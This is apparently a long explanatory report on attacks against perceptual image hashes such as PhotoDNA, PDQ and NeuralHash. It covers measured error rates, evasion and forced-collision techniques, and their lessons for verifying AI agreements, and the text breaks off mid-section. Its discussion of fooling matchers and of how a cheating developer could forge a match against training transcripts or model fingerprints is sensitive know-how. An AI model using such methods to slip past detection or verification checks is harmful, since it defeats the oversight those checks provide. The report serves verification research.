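# Attacks on perceptual hashing and what they teach about verifying AI agreements

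## What is a perceptual hash, and what would an AI agreement need to check?

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image, designed to stay the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes the image, saves it in another format or makes another change that a viewer would hardly notice. Online platforms use these hashes to recognise images that a child-protection body or another platform has already identified as illegal, without having to store the images. Researchers have found ways to make the hashes of different images match, to alter an image so that its hash no longer matches the original, and to recover part of an image from its hash.

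An international agreement on AI would raise a similar recognition problem. If states or companies promised to keep certain data out of training, run only certain models or limit how they use their chips, somebody would have to check that they complied, often from a compact record and knowing that they had reasons to cheat. No published work seems to compare the two problems at length, so any lesson carried over from image hashing to AI is an inference, and less certain than the experimental results it rests on.

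### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a fixed-length string of bits called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash. A hash is usually far shorter than the file, so a computer can search millions of hashes quickly. Two organisations can also compare hashes without showing each other the files.

A cryptographic hash is designed so that nobody can forge a match. NIST's *hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives the usual requirements. Nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same hash, a second input that shares a given input's hash, or any input that produces a given hash. Matching pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, so the requirements only rule out finding them with a realistic amount of computing. Good functions also show what cryptographers call the avalanche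 effect, where flipping one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. Two files with the same cryptographic hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Different hashes show that the files differ, but not by how much.

That last property makes cryptographic hashes easy to beat as picture filters. Microsoft recounts that people circulating known abuse photographs could escape detection by resizing them or adding a small mark. Pictures also change without any intent to evade detection, because the services that carry them convert them along the way. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested Facebook's hashes on Australian police case files. They point to the harm to investigators, who have to look at every altered copy that the software fails to recognise, and conservatively estimate hundreds of thousands of these repeat exposures a year across Australian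 law enforcement.

A perceptual hash is designed not to have the avalanche effect. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simple version. It turns the picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid of tiles, and averages the grey within each tile. Each tile then becomes a 1 if it is brighter than the average of all 25, or a 0 if it is darker. The hash of Ofcom's sample picture is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

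Now suppose someone pastes a small logo over the middle tile, which moves the tile from one side of the average to the other. One bit of the perceptual hash changes. The table compares the perceptual hashes of the two files with invented 25-bit cryptographic hashes of the same files.

| Kind of hash | Before the edit | After the edit | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | 01000 01010 01110 01111 11011 | 1 of 25 |
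| Cryptographic (invented) | 10110 00101 11010 01001 10011 | 11010 01100 00011 11101 11100 | 13 of 25 |

Even this toy hash can make two kinds of error. Slight compression noise can flip the bit for a tile whose grey is very close to the average, so a harmless copy may differ from its original in several bits. Any other picture with the same layout of light and dark also gives the same 25 bits, whatever it depicts. In Ofcom's example, two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not, because the hash measures the image as a whole without identifying what it depicts.

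### The matching rule

Since a few bits may differ between a picture and its copy, a platform cannot simply ask whether two hashes are equal. It asks whether they are close enough. Two items x and y match if

d(H(x), H(y)) ≤ τ

where H(x) is the hash of x, d is a measure of distance between hashes, and τ is the matching threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. For strings of bits the usual distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the two strings differ. In the toy example d is 1, so the edited picture matches its original if τ is 1 or more and fails to match if τ is 0. With a cryptographic hash only τ = 0 makes sense, because past exact equality the distance carries no information.

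PDQ, the image hash that Dalins and colleagues tested, is a practical example of the rule. It produces 256 bits. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of them, and PDQ's designers treat a distance of 30 or less as a confident match. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the distance between unrelated pictures would have a standard deviation of 8. A distance of 30 would then be about twelve standard deviations below the mean, and chance matches would practically never happen. But unrelated real pictures can be closer than this model predicts because many look alike, such as head-and-shoulders portraits against a plain wall.

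Raising τ catches copies with heavier alterations, which reduces false negatives (copies the platform fails to match). It also increases false positives (unrelated pictures that match because their hashes happen to be close). In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared two thresholds for Microsoft's PhotoDNA on a collection of celebrity faces. Raising the threshold from 150 to 175 cut the false negative rate from 24.1% to 17.8% but increased the number of false positives from 1 to 32.

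With a better function, the distances for altered copies and the distances for unrelated pictures would overlap less. With a perfect one, some τ would separate the two groups completely, but Ofcom knew of no such function in 2022. The operator therefore has to choose which kind of error it would rather risk, and the choice depends on the use. A false match is a nuisance in an image search, but it can ruin someone's life if it leads to a police report.

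### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known child sexual abuse images. Its hashes are 1,152 bits long. Microsoft donated it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation, and offers it free to police and qualifying companies. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel list Gmail, Facebook, Reddit and Discord among its users. According to Microsoft's *How we use Technology to detect harmful content*, the company runs PhotoDNA on its own consumer services alongside MD5, an older hash that finds only exact copies. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, or the distance measure and threshold it uses, so outside researchers work with leaked code. They treat each hash as a list of numbers and commonly measure the straight-line distance between two lists, so their thresholds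 run to 150 or 175, compared with 30 for PDQ.

Facebook, now Meta, developed PDQ. Davis and Rosen (2019) announced the release of its code in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*. Anyone can read the code, including people who want to defeat PDQ. Davis and Rosen described a wider use than PhotoDNA's, covering child exploitation, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence. Facebook shares hashes of terrorist material with other companies through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, so that small platforms can take down pictures that large ones have already found.

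NeuralHash, which Apple presented in 2021, uses a neural network to reduce a picture to 96 bits. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a slightly cropped, resized or black-and-white copy is meant to have the same hash as its original. Apple intended the user's phone to hash each photograph before uploading it to iCloud Photos and compare the hash with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images. Checking content on the user's device before the device encrypts or uploads it is called client-side scanning. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

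In its security review of the plan, Apple (2021) uses "match threshold" to mean the number of matching pictures, initially 30, that an account had to accumulate before the company could decrypt any of them. This threshold is unrelated to the distance τ.

### What an attacker would want

A *collision* is two different inputs with the same fingerprint, and a *near-collision* is a pair within the matching threshold. Perceptual hashes are designed to produce many collisions, since a photograph and its compressed copy should match. A collision is a problem when the two pictures look different to a person. Such pairs can occur by accident, but an attacker who is free to choose both items would search for one deliberately, for instance to have a harmless item approved and later replace it with the other.

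A *second preimage* is an input that somebody makes or finds to match the fingerprint of one particular other input. It is harder to produce than a collision because the target is given in advance. Educated Guesswork's *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning*, a blog post on Apple's plan, describes how someone who wants to frame another person could make an innocuous picture whose hash matches one on the list of illegal pictures. Ofcom describes how someone who contributes to the list could alter an illegal picture until its hash matches that of a harmless one, such as a protest poster, and then submit it. The entry would look legitimate to any reviewer, and the system would afterwards flag the poster.

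*Evasion* means changing a listed item so that it no longer matches but remains essentially the same item. People who trade in the listed pictures want to do this, and they can evade a cryptographic hash by changing a single pixel. Educated Guesswork describes perceptual hashing as a trade-off that makes evasion harder and forgery easier. The trade-off was sensible while companies did the hashing on their own servers and kept the algorithm secret. It made less sense once the algorithm was on every phone, because anyone with a phone could then extract it.

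*Inversion* is recovering information about an input from its fingerprint alone. Someone who has obtained a list of hashes, or the hashes of another person's photographs, might use it to learn what the pictures show. Microsoft says that nobody can recreate an image from its PhotoDNA hash, but later research has raised some doubt about this.

The difficulty of these attacks depends on what the attacker knows. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only run the function and see its output. In a white-box attack, the attacker also knows how the function works internally.

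### What an AI agreement would have to check

When an AI agreement is verified, the *prover* makes a claim about its AI activity and the *verifier* checks it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, explain that a prover might declare a false dataset to hide that it trained on forbidden data. They assume a *covert adversary*, a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. An imperfect check can deter such a party if the odds of exposure are high enough, but a state that had decided to cheat whatever the consequences would be harder to stop.

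One of the two instruments that recur in the proposals is a *commitment*, a cryptographic hash handed over in advance, which fixes a record without revealing it. As a small example, Apple promised to publish a single root hash for each version of its operating system, computed from the entire encrypted list of image hashes. Users could compare it with the root hash shown on their own phones, and an auditor could check how Apple had assembled the list without the child-safety organisations handing over any images or raw hashes. An AI developer could likewise hand over a hash of its training records now and the records themselves only when an inspection requires them. The developer could not then change the records unnoticed, but the commitment would not show whether they were accurate to begin with.

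An *attestation* is evidence, often signed by hardware, that a stated program, model or dataset was used. Its value depends on what the hardware can measure and how well the hardware resists tampering. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, discusses power meters and network monitors that operators could add to existing chips. These devices could provide attestations of their energy and communication readings, but not of the computation inside the chip.

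The Board lists many things that parties might verify, including the number and location of chips, the data used, the safety protocols followed and the industry where a system is used. Three claims are closest to the problem of image matching.

The developer might have to show *which data trained a model*. Choi and colleagues propose that it hand over a *training transcript*, which records the data, the settings and the intermediate weights (the numbers that make up the model and that training adjusts). The verifier can then rerun a stretch of the training and compare the resulting weights with the declared ones. The two sets will never match exactly, because small irregularities in the hardware make even honest runs diverge. The verifier therefore divides the distance between them by the average distance the weights moved over that stretch, and accepts the result if it falls below a tolerance.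 Choi and colleagues observe that the tolerance trades false positives against false negatives. The rule has the same form as d(H(x), H(y)) ≤ τ, with weights in place of hashes.

An AI agreement might also need to check *which model is running*. If the running model should be a bit-for-bit copy of a registered one, comparing cryptographic hashes of the weights is enough, provided the verifier knows that the running model's hash came from the weights actually in use. But developers routinely compress models and train them a little further, and either change produces an entirely different cryptographic hash. To recognise the altered model, a verifier would need a *model fingerprint*, a measured property of the weights or behaviour that survives such changes. A model fingerprint is analogous to a perceptual hash because it must also tolerate legitimate changes while still telling different items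 apart.

The remaining claim concerns *what the chips are doing*. An agreement might allow a data centre to serve users but forbid it to train large new models. There may be no file to hash, so the verifier has to infer what kind of computation a chip is running from signals such as power readings, network traffic or software logs. This is called *workload classification*, and it is again a judgement of similarity that depends on a threshold.

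### Forbidden lists and declared lists

The image systems all compare content with a list of forbidden items, and the platform raises an alarm when something matches. A cheat will therefore try to evade a match. False matches harm other people, either an innocent user whose photograph happens to resemble an item on the list or the victim of a deliberately forged match.

Much of the checking under an AI agreement would work from a list of declared items: the dataset in the transcript, the registered model, the permitted workload. The verifier raises an alarm when something doesn't match the list. A miss therefore triggers a false alarm against an honest party, while a cheat needs a false match, an undeclared item that passes for a declared one. In hashing, this is called a second preimage. This difference between misses and false matches follows from raising the alarm on a mismatch, and no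 experiment established it.

Raising the threshold τ on a forbidden list makes evasion harder but false accusations more likely. On a declared list, it spares honest parties some false alarms but makes it easier for a cheat to forge a match. A cryptographic hash is nearly useless for a forbidden list, because changing one pixel defeats it, but it is excellent for a declared list if the honest party can reproduce the declared item bit for bit. When the honest party can't do that, as with rerun training or a compressed model, the verifier has to allow some tolerance, which makes forgery easier.

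Checking a single claim can involve both lists. Suppose an agreement bans training on a certain collection of texts about writing cyberattacks. The verifier would search the developer's declared dataset for those texts, and a cheating developer would want the search to miss them. The verifier would also have to confirm that the declared dataset is the one that produced the model. If it isn't, the developer would need a false match to pass this second check.

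## How often do image hashes fail when nobody is attacking them?

Perceptual hashes produce both false matches and misses even when nobody is attacking them. An attacker can only add to these errors, so operators have to plan for at least this many. Companies and officials have described false matches as extraordinarily rare. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found enough of them among photographs of faces to dispute this. But the two sides mostly count different things, and on one reading of the best-known claim, their figures are nearly the same.

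### The advertised error rates

The error rate usually quoted for PhotoDNA is one in 50 billion. Hany Farid (2019), who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, gave this figure to a committee of the US Congress in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*. In that testimony, he didn't explain how the rate was estimated or whether it is per picture or per comparison between pictures. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) repeats the figure as an estimate from testing, but cites only Farid's testimony.

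One in 50 billion was a target about a decade before Farid presented it in testimony as an expected error rate. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid listed requirements in 2008 for a technology that would analyse a picture in under two milliseconds, recognise at least 99% of illegal pictures, wrongly flag no more than one in 50 billion, and reveal nothing identifiable about a picture's content. When the interviewer on SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021) read out similar requirements, Farid agreed that they were "set up to fail" and said that any one of them would have been impossible to meet, even in 2021. He added that the technology companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem, so he may not have meant the remark to apply to PhotoDNA.

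Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, mentions an even more favorable claim, attributed to NCMEC, that PhotoDNA makes fewer than one false match in a trillion and misses under 2% of copies. Steinebach suspects that the claim mixes measurements with mathematical assumptions.

Apple's "one in a trillion" claim is about the chance of wrongly flagging an account. The company compared 100 million ordinary photographs with hashes of NCMEC's collection and found three false matches, or about one for every 33 million photographs. It found none among 500,000 other pictures, all adult pornography. To be cautious, Apple then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and required 30 matching pictures to keep that chance below one in a trillion. The figure therefore depends on the 30-picture requirement at least as much as on NeuralHash. Open Privacy, a Canadian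 non-profit, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photographs showed, and that NeuralHash might not work equally well on every kind of image.

### The test on celebrity faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested that possibility on six sets of 202,599 pictures each, drawn from two public collections. One set contained pictures without people from PASS, and another contained unaltered celebrity portraits from CelebA. The other four contained the same portraits with light, medium or heavy blurring, or with only the face blurred, because people who make abuse images may blur faces to hide who they are.

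The researchers ran leaked PhotoDNA code and a copy of NeuralHash taken from an iPhone, without using any knowledge of how either works. They looked for matches within each set of pictures and judged by eye whether the matching pictures looked alike. They counted doubtful cases as correct matches, which favours the hash functions.

An ideal 96-bit hash should produce its first accidental match after about 2^48 pictures, or 280 trillion. The exponent is half of 96 because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures. NeuralHash gave two different portraits the same hash after about 2^16 pictures of unblurred faces, or roughly 70,000.

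| Set | False matches (NeuralHash) | Pictures hashed before the first one | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human | 0 | none found | not measured |
| Faces, unblurred | 12 | 2^16.1 | 64.7% |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | 2^15.2 | 65.9% |
| Faces, only the face blurred | 6 | 2^16.1 | 77.3% |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | 2^12.6 | 57.9% |
| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | 2^11.6 | 47.3% |

PhotoDNA also made no false matches on the non-human pictures. On unblurred faces, it made one false match at a threshold of 150, after about 131,000 pictures, and 32 at a threshold of 175, the first after about 25,000. The closest false pair was at a distance of 144. Steinebach's earlier work had found no false matches below 200, which was partly why it recommended thresholds between 150 and 175.

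Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sent their findings to both companies before publishing. They report that Apple reproduced all the results and was looking into solutions. They also say their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. Apple replaced the NeuralHash files on its Mac computers around the end of 2023, without explanation, and the new version did no better. It again made 12 false matches on unblurred faces, and it made more than 1,000 on heavily blurred ones.

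It is harder to say what the results mean for the pictures platforms search for. The portraits are mostly frontal shots of celebrities, more than 70% of them white, with little background. Real abuse material is probably more varied, which could make false matches rarer. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold such material to help test this, but had received no positive reply when they submitted the paper.

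### What counts as a miss

The miss rates look even worse than the false-match rates, but they depend heavily on which pictures ought to match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found at least 4,629 pictures in the celebrity collection that duplicated or closely resembled another, and counted a miss whenever the hash failed to match them. Their examples include identical pictures, the same picture with a different colour filter, and two photographs of a person in nearly the same pose. Their printed counts for unblurred faces, 1,559 correct matches out of 4,629, give a miss rate of 66.3%, slightly above the 64.7% in the table.

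Whether a hash should match the last kind of pair is debatable. Two photographs taken a moment apart look alike, but neither is a copy of the other, so a hash designed to find copies could reasonably treat them as different. Identical files always have identical hashes, so all the misses come from pairs that differ. These results therefore don't show that NeuralHash fails to recognise two-thirds of copies.

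Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on copies he made himself. He took 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, used ordinary image software to recompress, resize or crop each one, and checked whether PhotoDNA still recognised it. At a threshold of 150 it recognised nearly 99% of the recompressed and resized copies, and at 175 more than 99%. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found miss rates of 24.1% and 17.8% at those thresholds, and say that their results contradict Steinebach's. Both results can be right, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used whatever similar pairs their collection happened to contain instead of making copies.

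PhotoDNA did much worse with cropping. When Steinebach cut nine rows and nine columns of pixels from the edges of pictures 400 pixels long, PhotoDNA recognised only 16% of them at a threshold of 150 and 56% at a threshold of 175. When he cut 19 of each, it recognised none at either threshold. People often crop pictures without meaning to hide them, so a platform could miss many copies even if its hash handled compression perfectly.

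For their NeuralHash figures, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only exact matches, although they read Apple's documents as also allowing near matches. Accepting near matches would have meant fewer misses but more false matches.

### Effective hash length

NeuralHash has 96 bits and PhotoDNA has 1,152, yet both matched different faces about as often as an ideal hash of around 30 bits would. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measure this with a hash's effective length, n′, which is the number of fair, independent bits that would produce the same number of false matches. Two unrelated pictures match with probability 2^(−n′).

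One reason for the shortening is that some bits are biased. If a bit equals 1 in a fraction p of pictures, two unrelated pictures agree on it with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Two unrelated pictures agree on a fair bit, one that is 1 half the time, with probability 0.5. If the bit is 1 with probability 0.8, they agree with probability 0.68, and the bit is only a little more than half as useful as a fair one for telling pictures apart. In the 25-tile hash described earlier, most portraits would have a bright patch in the middle, so the middle tile would nearly always be 1 and would do little to distinguish one person's portrait from another's. In a sample of 30,000 non-human pictures, every NeuralHash bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and for heavily blurred faces, 61 did.

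Bits can also be correlated. If two neighbouring tiles both cover the forehead, they will usually be bright or dark together, so the second tile's bit adds little information. If two bits always agree, one of them is redundant. Independent fair bits should agree about half the time. The share of NeuralHash bit pairs that agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time was 0.22% for non-human pictures, 14% for unblurred faces and 48% for heavily blurred faces.

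Correlation between bits seems to matter far more than bias. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that if the bits were biased but independent, the first false match between unblurred faces should have come after about 2^43.5 pictures, as it would for a fair hash of about 87 bits. The first match actually came after about 2^16 pictures, which is far too early for bias alone to explain.

To estimate n′ they worked backwards from the matches. In a set of N unrelated pictures, an ideal hash of length n′ would lead to about

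q = N × [1 − (1 − 2^(−n′))^(N−1)]

pictures that share a hash with some other picture. Putting in the observed q and solving for n′ gives 30.7 bits for NeuralHash on unblurred faces and 26.0 on heavily blurred ones. For PhotoDNA it gives 34.2 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29.2 at 175. Part of PhotoDNA's loss comes from the threshold itself, since each hash matches everything within that distance. Where there were enough false matches to check, the formula also predicted closely how they accumulated as the set grew.

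A hash's effective length depends on the pictures and the threshold as well as the hash function. A test on varied pictures can make a hash seem much longer than it effectively is for the narrower group that matters. Model fingerprints under an AI agreement could have a similar problem. A developer might show that a fingerprint never confuses unrelated models, but an inspector would often need to distinguish models with similar designs and training data. The image results can't show how large this effect would be for models, but they are a good reason to test fingerprints on models that are similar without being designed to fool the test.

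### Errors per comparison, per picture and per set

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the actual false positive rates are many orders of magnitude higher than one in 50 billion. Whether that is right depends on what the 50 billion refers to. The conversions below are not in their paper but follow from its counts.

Removing the near-duplicates left 197,970 different portraits, which form about 19.6 billion pairs (197,970 × 197,969 / 2). At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA wrongly matched one of these pairs, an error rate of about 1 in 20 billion *per comparison*. That is within a factor of three of the advertised figure, but a single false match is weak evidence about the rate. If the pairs were independent, it would be compatible with any rate from about 1 in 3.5 billion to 1 in 770 billion.

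But a platform compares each uploaded picture with a whole list. If the list holds L hashes and the error rate per comparison is a small number c, the chance that an innocent picture matches something on it is about

L × c

With a million hashes on the list, the error rate *per picture* is about 1 in 20,000. Farid estimated that Facebook received about a billion uploads a day. If the error rate for those uploads were the same as for these portraits, there would be about 50,000 false matches every day.

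| What is counted (PhotoDNA, unblurred faces) | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per comparison | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 610 million |
| False matches per picture, against a million hashes | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 610 |
| False matches per day, for a billion pictures | 50,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share of the test set that matched another picture in it | 0.001% | 0.03% |

The last row is what Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call the false positive rate, the share of pictures in a set that match at least one other picture in the set. It rises as the set grows because each picture has more others to match. They estimate that at a threshold of 150 it would reach 0.005% for a million pictures and 0.51% for 100 million. At a threshold of 175, it would reach 16.1% for 100 million.

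A platform has no reason to compare its users' photographs with each other, so these percentages do not directly describe what its users would experience. They can be read as error rates per picture if the platform's list has as many hashes as the set has pictures. The estimate of 0.005% for a million pictures equals the 1 in 20,000 in the table, and the 0.51% would apply to a platform with 100 million hashes on its list.

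Farid's figure of one in 50 billion could be a rate per comparison or a rate per picture. If it is per comparison, it is consistent with the result at a threshold of 150, but the measured rate at 175 is about 80 times worse, and outsiders don't know which threshold Microsoft uses. If it is per picture, it is wrong by a factor of about 2.5 million for faces and a list of a million hashes. The 2008 requirement suggests the per-picture reading, because it was about misclassifying "an image". So does Farid's testimony, which compares the figure with an image classifier that gets about one picture in ten wrong. To achieve one error per 50 billion pictures against a million hashes, PhotoDNA could make only one false match in 50 quadrillion comparisons, and no test of this size could show a rate that low.

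The same conversion would matter in an AI agreement. If a monitor wrongly flagged only one hour of chip use in a million, it would still raise a false alarm about every ten hours at a data centre with 100,000 chips. A treaty that sets a maximum error rate would have to specify whether the rate applies to a comparison, a chip, a model or a year of inspections. Inspectors would also need to know how many entries each item is compared with, since an undeclared model is more likely to match a declared one by accident when the register of declared models is longer.

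### Evidence from ordinary use

Several results suggest that false matches are much rarer outside collections of portraits. Steinebach found none at thresholds up to 200, either among his 2,000 cheerleader photographs or when he compared 600 randomly chosen pictures with a general collection of 160,000. The closest pair of distinct photographs in the general collection had a distance of 221 and seemed to show the same scene moments apart. But Steinebach calls his experiments minimal compared with practical use, and the two tests together made only about 98 million comparisons. Even at the false-match rate that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found for faces at a threshold of 175, that many comparisons would have had only about a 15% chance of producing at least one false match.

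Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) describes a much larger search, run on NeuralHash soon after Apple announced its plan. Brad Dwyer, a founder of the computer-vision company, hashed all 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard research collection. Excluding exact duplicates, he found 595 matches, nearly all between versions of the same picture. Two were false matches between pictures with plain backgrounds: a nail matched a ski, and a hatchet matched a nematode worm.

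Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their paper as the first to demonstrate natural collisions in NeuralHash, meaning matches between pictures that nobody altered to make them match. Dwyer's two pairs predate it by several years, but the later paper adds evidence that such matches are far more common among faces. Roboflow gives the rate for Dwyer's pairs as two in two trillion, but that total counts each pair twice. Counting each pair once leaves about one trillion, for a rate of 1 in 510 billion. The rate for unblurred faces was 1 in 1.6 billion, about 300 times as high.

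Apple's test is the most direct evidence on NeuralHash, because it used hashes of the real material. At the rate for faces, a list of a million hashes would have produced a false match for about one photograph in 1,600. Apple found a false match for one photograph in 33 million. Its list may have been much shorter than a million, but that could hardly explain the whole difference. Ordinary photographs probably resemble the pictures on the list much less than celebrity portraits resemble each other. A user with mostly portraits might still be at higher risk than Apple's average suggests.

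Platforms also publish error rates from their daily operations, but these are shares of the items they flagged. Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) reports that the company acted on about 1.5 million pictures and videos in private messages involving EU users during 2024. Users appealed about 76,900 of those decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800, or 0.12% of the items it had acted on. This figure leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed and all the pictures that Meta scanned without flagging. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that the 0.12% is in line with their own estimates for PhotoDNA, but the similarity means little because their estimates are shares of all the pictures in a set.

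According to the European Commission, Google's human reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items flagged by hash matching in 2023 and 10 of 1,834 in 2024, or about 1.1% and 0.5%. These percentages depend on how much illegal material is in circulation as well as on the hash. If no illegal images were in circulation, every alarm would be false. Similarly, if nearly everyone obeyed an AI agreement, most alarms could be false even if the test for violations were very accurate.

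Only Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn told the European Commission how much they had scanned. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified a little over 26,000 as abuse material. If all those items had been pictures that produced false matches at the same rate as celebrity portraits, and the list had held a million hashes, PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150 would have produced about 490,000 false matches, and reviewers would have had to reject nearly 19 for every real match. Google's reviewers rejected fewer than one flagged item in 80, so the pictures people ordinarily send and store most likely produce far fewer false matches than portraits do.

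## How easily can someone force a false match or avoid a true one?

Anyone with a copy of an image hash function and time to experiment can avoid a true match almost every time. Forcing a false match is harder and tends to leave more visible marks, but researchers have done it for most of the pictures they tried with PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. Attackers succeed much less often when they don't know how the function works and can run it only a few thousand times. Much of the disagreement in the research is about whether real attackers face those limits.

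### The first NeuralHash collision

Apple announced its scanning plan in early August 2021. NeuralHash was already in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021). On 18 August, someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction of NeuralHash, and hours later another person produced two different images with the same hash. Apple replied that the reconstructed version was not the final one, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a round-up of the coverage on Michael Tsai's blog.

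Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* identifies the second person as Cory Cornelius and argues that the collision was unsurprising and changed little. A matching pair does no harm unless one of the two images is on the list. On his blog, Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier expected harmless images that match the list to come next, and he faulted Apple for considering the cryptography but not how people would attack the whole system.

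### Avoiding a match

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) tested such attacks on NeuralHash with 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. The researchers had extracted NeuralHash from a Mac, so they knew exactly how it worked. At first they counted an attack as successful if it changed even one of the hash's 96 bits. They succeeded with every photograph, and the alterations were hardly visible. When they tried to alter as few pixels as possible, they succeeded with 98% of the photographs and changed an average of 21.5 pixels in each.

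Changing one bit of a picture's hash is enough to evade a system that accepts only exact matches, but not one that also accepts near matches. Struppek and colleagues also raised the number of bits that had to change, in stages, to half the hash. The hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ by about that much. They still succeeded every time. The altered pictures averaged 0.96 on a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical.

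It is sometimes possible to avoid a match without knowing how the hash works. Struppek and colleagues applied ordinary edits to nearly 1.3 million photographs. Moderate compression changed only about 2% of the hash's bits on average, but several other edits found in any photo program changed around a third.

An attacker who can run the function but not inspect it can also avoid a match very reliably. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested PDQ and four simpler hashes, but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. They assumed that the attacker knew the threshold and could run the function as often as necessary, as someone might if it were on their own phone. An attack succeeded if the altered picture's hash was further from the original's than the threshold allowed. They attacked 10,000 pictures with each hash and failed only once, on one of the simpler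 hashes.

Jain and colleagues tested PDQ at thresholds of 70 to 90, far wider than the recommended 30. The recommended threshold should be easier still to evade. Evading PDQ required the most noticeable changes to pictures. At the widest thresholds, 73% of pictures needed a typical change of no more than 0.10 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, compared with between 84% and 100% for the other hashes. Jain and colleagues call changes of this size imperceptible, which seems generous for a tenth of the full brightness range.

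If a platform added an altered picture's hash to its list, it would often still miss the next altered version of the same picture. Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures, and the hashes of each picture's versions were about as far from one another as the threshold.

Later work extended these results to PhotoDNA. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues evaded it in under an hour with an attack that requires knowing only whether two pictures match, but they gave only an example, not a success rate. In *Atkscopes*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to evade PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and pHash, an older open-source function, with 50 pictures each. They succeeded every time.

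Technologies such as PhotoDNA can recognise images after some simple modifications, such as recompression, but not after the deliberate ones in these experiments. This is hard to reconcile with *Separating fact from fiction*, in which the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a child-protection body, assures readers that such technologies can recognise images even after someone has modified them to evade detection.

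### Why a perceptual hash can be steered

An attacker trying to match a cryptographic hash gets no useful feedback, because the avalanche effect makes a near miss look like any other failure. A perceptual hash changes gradually with its input, so an attacker can make a small change, see whether the hash moved in the right direction, and continue from there.

For hashes such as PDQ, Jain and colleagues worked out how small an alteration can be. A central step in these hashes multiplies the picture by a fixed matrix A. An alteration δ therefore shifts the result by Aδ. The matrix never lengthens what it multiplies, so

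‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

where ‖·‖ is the straight-line length. To shift the result by a distance T, the attacker has to alter the picture by at least T in total. This gives the hash some protection, but the minimum is low because the attacker can spread the alteration over the whole picture. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and a T of 1.6, the widest threshold they used for one of the hashes, the typical change per pixel is 1.6/32, or 0.05. Their black-box attack made no use of this mathematics, yet it needed no more than twice the minimum for 96% of pictures.

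NeuralHash is easier to manipulate than PhotoDNA or PDQ because it is a neural network. Someone with a copy can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the hash, just as developers calculate the effect of changing each weight when they train the network. Prokos and colleagues could not do this for the other two, so they estimated each pixel's effect by running each function many times on slightly altered pictures.

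A huge number of possible pictures also share each hash, and an attacker needs only one that looks right.

Better engineering can increase the size of the alteration an attacker needs. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, added a defence to eight hashes that use neural networks, which cut the average success rate of white-box evasion from 98.6% to 11.8%. But their mathematical guarantee covers only small alterations, and part of the defence modifies each reference picture before publication. A platform could do that for a copyrighted photograph but not for an abuse image that is already circulating.

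### Why a wider threshold doesn't help

The simplest response to evasion is to raise the matching threshold τ, but this also makes false matches easier to force. In PDQ, an attacker has to change at least τ + 1 bits of a listed picture's hash to evade a match. The hashes of unrelated pictures differ by about 128 bits, so to force a match the attacker has to make about 128 − τ of those bits agree.

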